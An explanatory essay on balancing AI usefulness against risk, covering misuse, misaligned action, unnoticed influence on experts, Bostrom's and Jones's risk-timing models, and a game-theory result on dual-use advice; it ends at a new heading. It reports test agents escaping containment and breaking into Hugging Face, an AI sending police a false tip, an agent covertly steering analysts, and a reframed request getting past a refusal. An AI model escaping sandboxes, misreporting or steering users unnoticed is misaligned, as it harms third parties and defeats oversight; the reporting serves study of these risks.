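# Keeping capable AI useful while limiting its dangers, including influence that people cannot detect

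## What capable AI assistants offer and where the danger lies

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person who writes to it in ordinary language. Two widely used examples are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. People use them to draft letters, write software, read scientific papers and think through medical or financial decisions. The abilities that make an assistant helpful also serve people who want to do harm, and an assistant that gives good advice is well placed to influence the people who take it. A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe, whether through the system's training, its software, its terms of access or the law. Many safeguards also make the assistant less useful to honest users.

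### From language model to agent

These assistants are built on large language models, programs that take in text and compute which words are likely to come next. A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, are set by training, not written by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes the process. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned many patterns but has no consistent way of responding to users.

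In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward the outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, the outputs that a checker can verify. An assistant's answers therefore reflect what the raters liked and what the developers rewarded, as well as the original training text. This may not matter much for a question with one right answer. When more than one answer is defensible, the model may still favour one, and that favoured answer is the assistant's lean. Developers can introduce a lean on purpose, but it can also arise without anyone choosing it.

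The finished assistant is the model plus surrounding software, such as a chat window, web search and filters. It becomes an agent when developers connect the model to tools that act, such as a browser or a program that runs code, and let it work in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model proposes the next step. The person sets the goal and may not look again until the end. Someone who asks an assistant for code can read it before running it, but an agent may have already run it.

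### What the systems did in 2026

In 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation from his old subfield. He wanted a task that he knew was hard because he had tried something similar. He also wanted the difficulty to lie in computation, since nobody can say how hard a new idea is to find until somebody has found it. Claude completed the calculation about a month later, as von Hippel recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). The result is a "nine-loop amplitude", a very precise approximation of how particles scatter in a simplified physical theory. Anthropic published his account on its own site, so it is partly a showcase, but von Hippel set the task before Claude attempted it and judged the result himself.

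Everyday use is less dramatic but far more common. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use a leading AI system each week. Anthropic's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions to learn what scientists do with Claude (*AI for scientific discovery*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also found that AI systems had made more accurate diagnoses than physicians in some simulated settings, but were not reliable enough for real clinics.

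By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. By August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the company's employees, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people took up the new tools. But they also found that reading everything the agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so people have begun to build tools to monitor the agents' work. Anthropic is reporting on its own product and is an unusually keen adopter, so other workplaces may look quite different.

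Help and danger lie closest together in computer security, because the ability to find flaws is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. An attacker could use the same list to break in. OpenAI faced this problem with a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September its officials told reporters that Astra could find more vulnerabilities than the best model the company then offered the public. OpenAI had decided that Astra needed extra safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*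 (2026).

By then OpenAI's systems had done damage without any human attacker. In July the company was testing the hacking ability of several models in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

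### Misuse, misaligned action and influence

These cases contain different dangers, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system does what that person wants. For example, a fraudster might have an assistant write convincing messages in the name of a victim's bank. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common it is. They also report that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use AI in their operations.

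In misaligned action, the system pursues an aim that its developers and users did not intend, and the people involved may mean no harm. In July, OpenAI's researchers wanted a measurement from a test, but the agents tried to get the test solved in ways that nobody had approved. In a smaller case, Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an internal test at Anthropic, according to *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

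An AI assistant can influence the people it advises even without a criminal user or an agent that is out of control. The clearest example is a trial that Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin describe in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme. The analysts had to make choices with two reasonable answers, such as whether to measure harvest per hectare or per unit of money spent. For each choice, a coin flip hidden from the analysts decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that answer without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

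The analysts matched the coin in 86 per cent of the methodological choices, compared with about half if the agent had had no influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) notes that more than three quarters of them later repeated the agent's arguments when they explained what they had done, but only 15 per cent mentioned the AI in any explanation. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial. The researchers had deliberately made the agent's leans stronger than usual, so the 86 per cent figure does not estimate its influence on an ordinary working day. Still, most of the analysts adopted preferences set by a coin, even though they were competent and knew the job.

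These dangers overlap. A propagandist who uses an assistant to sway voters is misusing it, and a misaligned system might persuade people to get its way. Bengio and colleagues divide the subject differently, placing deliberate manipulation under malicious use and people's habit of trusting AI output without scrutiny under risks to society at large. Treating influence separately is still useful in practice, because when someone asks an honest question and gets a truthful but slanted answer, there is no bad intent for a filter to catch and no forbidden action to block.

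### Why a steered person may not complain

A break-in leaves damaged machines, records of activity and a company with a grievance. According to Avcioglu, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Outsiders could then examine what the agents had done, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of such work on OpenAI's premises. Fraud also has victims, who notice that their money is missing. Some thefts go unnoticed for years, and an agent could leave a flaw in software that nobody finds, but in both cases there is something to find.

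An analyst who followed the coin may have handed in a report with no mistakes, because both options were sound, and no later test will show that harvest per hectare was the wrong thing to measure. Harm can be easier to establish in medical imaging. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it, which researchers could establish because each cancer was either there or not.

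Asking people whether something influenced them is not a reliable way to tell, and this was true before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and cited the neighbourhood, the property and their own judgement.

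Noticing an AI's influence may not give people much protection from it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, found that participants made different decisions when the AI adapted its advice to their context. They also reported feeling more influenced than other participants did, but the researchers detected no change in how people rated the AI. Lower ratings could have been a sign that people objected. The lack of a detected change in ratings is weaker evidence than the change in decisions, because an experiment can fail to detect a difference that exists. Still, it seems that a person can sense an AI's influence, not mind it, and go along with it.

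For a single analyst, this influence may be little different from ordinary advice. People often absorb their colleagues' opinions without crediting them, and if either option is defensible, it is hard to say who has lost anything. The concern is greater when one model advises a whole profession, because human advisers lean in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas copies of a model may all lean the same way. The Insider quotes a warning from the trial that the preferences of AI systems may be arbitrary or at odds with people's interests, and could shape policy and research although nobody chose them.

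Unnoticed influence is an effect on a person's beliefs or choices that the person does not recognise or does not trace to its source. It is undetectable only if an outside reader of the conversation could not find it either.

### Where safeguards act

Some safeguards use a program called a classifier to sort requests into allowed and suspect, and the assistant refuses the suspect ones. This can catch misuse, at least when the wording reveals the user's purpose. It also produces false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard treats as dangerous, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses.

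Developers can also limit what the system can do. They may keep hazardous material out of the training data, confine an agent to a sealed environment, or offer tiered access, which gives verified users abilities that the public does not get. These limits do not depend on guessing anyone's intentions, so they can help against misaligned action as well as misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a layered approach: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when the company begins using a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. The failure of the sealed environment in July shows why layers are needed.

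None of this would have helped the 50 analysts. Their requests were harmless, and the agent's abilities were what they had come for. A safeguard for them would have to act on how advice reaches a person. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the assistant state each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes reading time, which Anthropic's employees are short of.

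The remaining option is to restrict the developer. *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners during assessments, and that it had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over their hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies sometimes hold themselves back. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety work, and that Amodei wants laws that would let regulators block a release after mandatory testing. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Business Standard. Delaying a new model affects everyone, including the patients and researchers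 it would have helped.

Two questions follow. The first is how much less useful safety measures make an assistant, and whether the people who lose that usefulness are the ones the measures protect. The second is what anyone can do about influence that people do not notice, when nobody has complained and nothing has malfunctioned.

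## How much benefit is worth giving up for how much safety

A graph is the easiest way to see how much usefulness a safeguard sacrifices. One axis shows usefulness, meaning how well people with legitimate aims get what they need from the assistant. The other shows risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Each safeguard, or combination of safeguards, is a point on the graph. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to choose a dominated option. The remaining options form the frontier, the only place where more safety requires giving up usefulness.

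Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about computer security. It receives 10,000 requests a month, 9,900 from honest users and 100 from attackers. The company has five options, with invented figures:

| Option | Honest requests answered | Attackers' requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 9,900 | 100 |
| Filter that blocks a list of words | 8,400 | 40 |
| Classifier that reads the whole conversation | 9,600 | 30 |
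| The same classifier plus an identity check | 9,000 | 10 |
| Refusing every security question | 0 | 0 |

Switching from the word filter to the classifier makes the service both safer and more useful, because the classifier serves more honest users and fewer attackers. Adding the identity check stops 20 more attacks but also blocks 600 answers to honest users, or 30 per attack. Refusing every request stops the last ten attacks but blocks another 900 answers for each one. The company should stop at the classifier if an attack does as much harm as ten answers to honest users do good, and add the identity check if it does as much harm as 100 do good. Refusing every request makes sense only if an attack does more harm than 900 of those answers do good.

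Some apparent trade-offs are just the result of poor safeguards. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that the same techniques often make an AI system both more useful and less risky, because a system that does what its developer intended is better on both counts. As an exception, they describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. It gave a tester who posed as an anti-AI radical suggestions for assassinating named people in the field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, give programming, a dual-use ability, as an example of a real trade-off. Under some assumptions, no better design can remove such a conflict.

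The company in the example could at least estimate the damage from an attack. It is much harder to say how much usefulness to give up when the possible harm is the end of humanity.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an argument that puts an enormous value on avoiding that outcome. It has five premises:

1. An advanced civilisation could support vast numbers of people around other stars. Bostrom assumes ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies and ten billion people around each. On these figures, every second of delay in settling them costs more than ten trillion potential lives.
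2. Those lives would be worth living.
3. Value adds up across people, and a life does not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks that weaker versions of this premise would also do.
4. Humanity might never settle the stars at all, because of an existential catastrophe, which either wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential.
5. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically influence last for years or decades.

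The first three premises alone seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but the last two make safety more important than speed, because a catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future and a delay only a small part. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years then loses one per cent of the total, and lowering the chance of losing everything by one percentage point saves the same amount on average.

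This argument favors safety, and it supports delay only if delay makes a catastrophe less likely. It also depends heavily on the third premise. Someone who sees no loss when a possible person never comes to exist can accept Bostrom's astronomical claims and still reject his conclusion. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that democratic governments cannot base policy on such arguments, because they would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

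### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom also considered "person-affecting" views, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist. On such a view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and the people who never come to exist lose nothing. In 2003 he put the loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, which he thought comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically outweigh everything else.

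Bostrom thought there was at least a one per cent chance that some people then alive would survive until medicine could halt ageing. They might then live for an extraordinarily long time, but a delay could take that chance away. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, while someone who counts all future lives should always put safety before speed.

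Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this balance into a model. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that is far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. In the model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. When the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years as long as

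(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. This startling threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting may be better than either choice, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Suppose the risk of dying in the launch starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by five percentage points. In that year 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so only about 1.25 per cent die because of the wait, and waiting is better. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, a year's research lowers it by only half a point and almost 2.4 per cent die because of the wait, so it is better to launch at once.

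Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. The best delay is zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a 10 per cent yearly fall, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months if the starting risk is 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it is 50 per cent.

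Small changes to the assumptions can greatly change how long it is best to delay a launch. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 50 per cent and research removes only one per cent of it a year. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If, in addition, life after the launch is twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately.

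In a more detailed version of the model, safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. A pause is then most valuable between building the system and releasing it widely, so Bostrom advises building it quickly and slowing down before release. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

His case for speed assumes there is no other way to avoid death from ageing. He accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify much longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely one is. He also leaves out future generations and warns that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. The 2026 paper does not refute the 2003 one, because the two count different people. This accounts for much of the difference between the 2003 paper's delay of millions of years and the 2026 paper's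 delay of months.

### What extra wealth is worth

AI might bring economic growth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for that growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption (what people can buy and use) by 10 per cent but also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and if people survive, they keep their higher standard of living permanently.

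Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g.

The right side is g, the extra growth. The left side multiplies δ, the yearly chance of extinction, by v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the cost is 6 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer they have more to lose, so v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the cost is 12 per cent from the start, so they should never begin.

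How long it takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. At the same yearly risk, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

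In a second model the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and the AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
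|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable can gain only a little more well-being. The model sets no such limit on the value of longer life. Jones describes health gains and extinction as being "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. Whether a large gamble could be reasonable therefore depends much more on how AI affects medicine than on how it affects incomes.

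Giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI does not lengthen lives, much as in *Astronomical Waste*. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this calculation assumes that society must adopt the AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered. A society that could have the same long lives a few decades later would have little reason to accept such a high risk.

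### Guesses, irreversible harm and unequal stakes

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Jones calls his yearly risks of one and two per cent "completely made up", and in one case doubling the risk from the lower figure changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none. The calculations can also be wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's work to include decisions about pausing. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected version showed that a pause was sometimes the best choice.

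These models are better at showing which assumptions matter than at producing a figure to act on. A conclusion deserves more confidence if it holds across a wide range of guesses, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches one that does. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life, so avoiding a one per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average output. He ran his model many times, varying the risk of extinction from zero to 2 per cent and, widely, how much of that risk money could remove. On average, the best level of spending on safety was more than 8 per cent of GDP a year. At least one per cent was justified in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

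Another objection is that extinction is permanent, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like. This is a good reason to wait if waiting will reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom added safety tests to his model, so the launch decision could depend on their results. The tests lengthened the average wait by almost two years in one scenario, because failures justified holding back, and shortened it by about two years in another, because good results justified launching sooner. Tests are useful in both cases, but only if the people in charge are prepared to act on the results.

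People who die during a delay also never receive the benefits. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence would not save all of them as soon as it arrived, but a year's delay would mean that some patients die before a cure that could have saved them. However, neither his model nor Jones's gives extra weight to the loss of humanity as a whole. Jones's model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. The many people who think extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than these thresholds allow.

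The surgery comparison is also weak because a heart patient consents to the operation and takes the risk alone, while launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Bostrom expects the old, the ill and the poor to gain most from an early launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Young people with comfortable lives should prefer a later one. He argues that giving priority to the worst-off therefore favours speed. That is persuasive only if the worst-off would receive the new treatments, and his analysis does not cover which countries and people would benefit most.

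The company that decides whether to release a system collects the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm. This can create what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A modest safety improvement can make things worse if it persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block releases that pose more risk than society will accept.

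### A single safeguard or a general slowdown

None of this settles whether an assistant should answer a nurse's question about fatal doses. A company can try a classifier on some of its traffic, count the false positives and switch it off the following week if it is doing more harm than good. Those who lose out are mostly users whose requests it refuses. The enormous stakes in *Astronomical Waste* help justify such a safeguard only if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely, so a filter against bank fraud has to be justified by the fraud it prevents.

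A general slowdown is harder to evaluate because it affects everyone and nobody can test it on a small scale first. Its benefit depends on what researchers do with the extra time and whether competitors slow down too. Spending more on safety is a separate option, and Jones's 2025 argument for it does not require anyone to stop building AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for development to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two. Bostrom sets out much of the case against slowing down. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making later progress more sudden and dangerous. A temporary halt could also become permanent. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading company slows down by itself and uses up its lead, but he puts current leads at only a few months. Anthropic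 later postponed a training run by at least six weeks, which fits within that limit. A delay of a year or two would require competitors to agree or governments to act, which brings back the dangers Bostrom lists. His model still gives some support to a delay of that length if it comes when a system is ready but not yet widely released, because he expects safety research to progress fastest then.

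## Whether advice can help the well-meaning without helping attackers

A safeguard that turns away attackers usually turns away some honest people too. A clever enough assistant might avoid this by finding advice that is useful only to people who mean well. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether such advice always exists.

In one everyday example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused when asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy. When told instead that a coworker might be planning this against the user, and asked what to expect, it listed tactics such as undermining someone in front of others, with examples of each. A bully could use that list just as well as a target. The dual-use problem is that the request doesn't reveal which purpose the person has in mind.

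The researchers then explained the difficulty to Claude and asked for an answer that would help the person only if they were sincere. Claude replied that no answer could do this completely, but that writing from the target's side would come close. It recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. A bully gains little from that advice, but a sincere person may have lost something too, because it left out examples that would have made the behaviour easier to recognise. One conversation can't settle whether a better answer exists, so Mattsson and colleagues turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

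### A game in which everyone hears the advice

The model is a game with a defender, an attacker and an AI that tries to help the defender. The conflict is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The AI can calculate more than either side, but it can't tell who is asking, so both sides can get whatever it says. The model also rules out secret codes that only the defender can read.

A small invented example shows what the players are trying to work out. A shop has a safe and a till, and its one guard can watch only one of them each night. The table gives the shop's loss:

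| | Thief goes for the safe | Thief goes for the till |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches the safe | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches the till | 3 | 0 |

A guard who always watches the safe leaves the till to any thief who notices. The shop does best if the guard watches the safe on three nights out of four, chosen at random, and the till on the other. A thief who goes for the safe then takes 3 on one night in four, and a thief who goes for the till takes 1 on three nights in four, so the average loss is 0.75 either way. Game theorists call this the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed average result. The attacker's counterpart, his minimax strategy, is to go for the safe one night in four and the till on the other three, which brings him 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands.

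Anyone can solve a table this small. Mattsson and colleagues consider tables so large that the players may not be able to solve them without help. They assume that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can, and prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
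- The advice is public, and the AI doesn't know who is asking.

The second condition asks for very little, since the AI would only have to keep the attacker in the dark once. The proof shows why full help to the defender makes even that impossible:

1. The attacker hears the same advice and can calculate at least as well as the defender, so he can work out her best strategy too.
2. He checks which of his attacks do the most damage against that strategy. In the shop, the safe and the till do equally well. His own best strategy uses only attacks that pass this check.
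3. His best strategy must also make every option that she uses equally good for her, which gives him a set of equations. If he goes for the safe with probability q, watching the safe costs the shop 1 − q and watching the till costs it 3q. Setting these equal gives q = 1/4.
4. The theorem covers "generic" games, which exclude certain coincidental ties. In these games the attacker has exactly as many useful attacks as the defender has useful options, so the equations have only one solution. He solves them and has his best strategy.

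In a large game, much of the difficulty lies in finding the few options that matter among thousands. The defender's best strategy reveals them.

The theorem is only interesting if solving the equations is easier than solving the original game. Solving these games is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving linear equations is in DET, a class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. Researchers believe that some problems in P lie outside DET, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, the attacker could find his strategy unaided, and the conflict would have nothing to do with the AI's advice.

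Even the hardest problems in P are manageable by ordinary standards, so a real attacker with a computer and enough time might not need the AI. Mattsson and colleagues therefore give another version based on a harder problem. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and both sides' best strategies depend on whether she can split them into exactly equal halves. She can if the strengths are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers. If an equal split exists, the attacker should choose the left target two thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. An AI that gives the defender her best strategy also lets the attacker work out whether an equal split exists, because he only has to add up the strengths at each target. This version assumes the attacker cannot solve the splitting problem alone, which requires P to differ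 from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but this is also unproven.

In these results, "harm" means only that the attacker can find his best strategy. The defender need not end up worse off than if the AI had said nothing. A shop that follows the advice loses 0.75 a night on average, even if the thief has read it too. A neighboring shop that never asked for advice is more exposed. Suppose its guard always watches the safe and an equally naive thief always goes for the safe. That shop loses nothing until the thief reads the advice, and 0.75 a night afterwards. Similarly, the bully's intended target may never have consulted an assistant.

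### When the AI knows something the players don't

Mattsson and colleagues also study players who lack facts rather than computing power. In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If exactly one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get 1/2 each.

Without advice, both players guess. The defender gets 1 when only she is right (a quarter of the time), 0 when only the attacker is right (another quarter), and 1/2 in the remaining half, so her average is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2.

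If the AI tells only the defender, she always goes to the treasure. The attacker joins her half the time, so she averages ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the treasure and get 1/2 each, the same as they expected without advice. The AI can't help the defender by announcing the treasure's location, because the location is equally useful to both sides.

Some facts are useful to only one side, and the AI can take advantage of this. In another game the defender chooses top or bottom, the attacker chooses left or right, and four situations are equally likely:

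| Situation | Whose choice matters | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Defender's | Bottom |
| B | Defender's | Top |
| C | Attacker's | Left |
| D | Attacker's | Right |

A win is worth 1. If nobody knows the situation, the defender wins half the time. If the AI always announces it, she wins in A and B and loses in C and D, so her average is still 1/2. But if the AI announces A and B and gives the same message in C and D, she wins in A and B, and the attacker has to guess between C and D. Her average is then (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 3/4. She couldn't do better if the AI told her everything in private, since her choice makes no difference in C or D.

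Claude's last answer about the coworker resembles this partial disclosure. Keeping notes helps a target and is little use to a bully, while examples of cutting remarks are useful to both. But choosing what to reveal can be hard. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) proves that, under an assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method always finds the public announcements that are best for one side of a zero-sum game. The result covers the worst cases, and many real ones may be easier. However, a real assistant would also have to know which facts an attacker could use, whereas the AI in the treasure game simply knows the truth.

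Mattsson and colleagues use two games that are not zero-sum to show that a competent AI can leave a defender worse off by trying to help her. In one game, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack that leaves her with a payoff of 2. If an AI can prove publicly that a defender is strong, the attacker leaves strong defenders alone, and they get 3. But he takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves weak defenders with −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Similarly, an assistant that would confirm to anyone that a hospital had good computer security could expose other hospitals to attack.

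Private advice can also leave the defender worse off. In the other game, she gets a payoff of 3 without advice. The AI gives her information that makes a bolder move worthwhile, the attacker expects that move and changes his own, and she ends up with 2. In both games the defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. An assistant that decides case by case will speak whenever speaking helps the defender it is advising, so a firm rule of silence on some subjects can protect defenders better.

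### How far the theorem reaches

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings in them, but they don't claim that most real situations are zero-sum. A thief wants to avoid prison as well as take the money, and a bully may want to keep their job. The nurse who asks about fatal doses has no opponent. Her question is still dual-use because she and a poisoner need the same fact, which is a simpler reason than the one the theorem gives.

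The proof also assumes that the attacker can use anything the defender can. Real attackers and defenders differ in skill, money and what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A leading state hacking team may learn nothing new from an assistant's answer, and a beginner may not be able to use it. But an assistant that explains each step probably brings more beginners into the zone.

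Defenders' ability to use the knowledge matters just as much. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so disclosing flaws often favours defenders, at least once the company has had time to prepare. Publishing research on making a dangerous virus helps defenders less if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which is expensive for a large building. They therefore thought openness would probably bring fewer security benefits in AI research than in computer security.

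They reject the excuse that someone else will publish the same thing anyway, and say researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. An AI company could make a similar excuse for answering a dangerous question, by saying that a competitor's assistant would answer it anyway.

Finally, the theorem is about perfect help, so it doesn't show how much safety an assistant could gain by being slightly less helpful. The games with missing facts suggest that the gain varies a great deal. In the game with four situations, withholding some facts doesn't hurt the defender, while in the treasure game, public advice can't help her at all.

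Giving up any one of the theorem's three conditions removes the conflict. A developer could publish the advice and accept that attackers will use it too, which is reasonable when the possible harm is small. For more dangerous subjects, the developer could instead find out who is asking, give only partial advice, or let defenders have the AI's help before attackers can get it.

### Finding out who is asking

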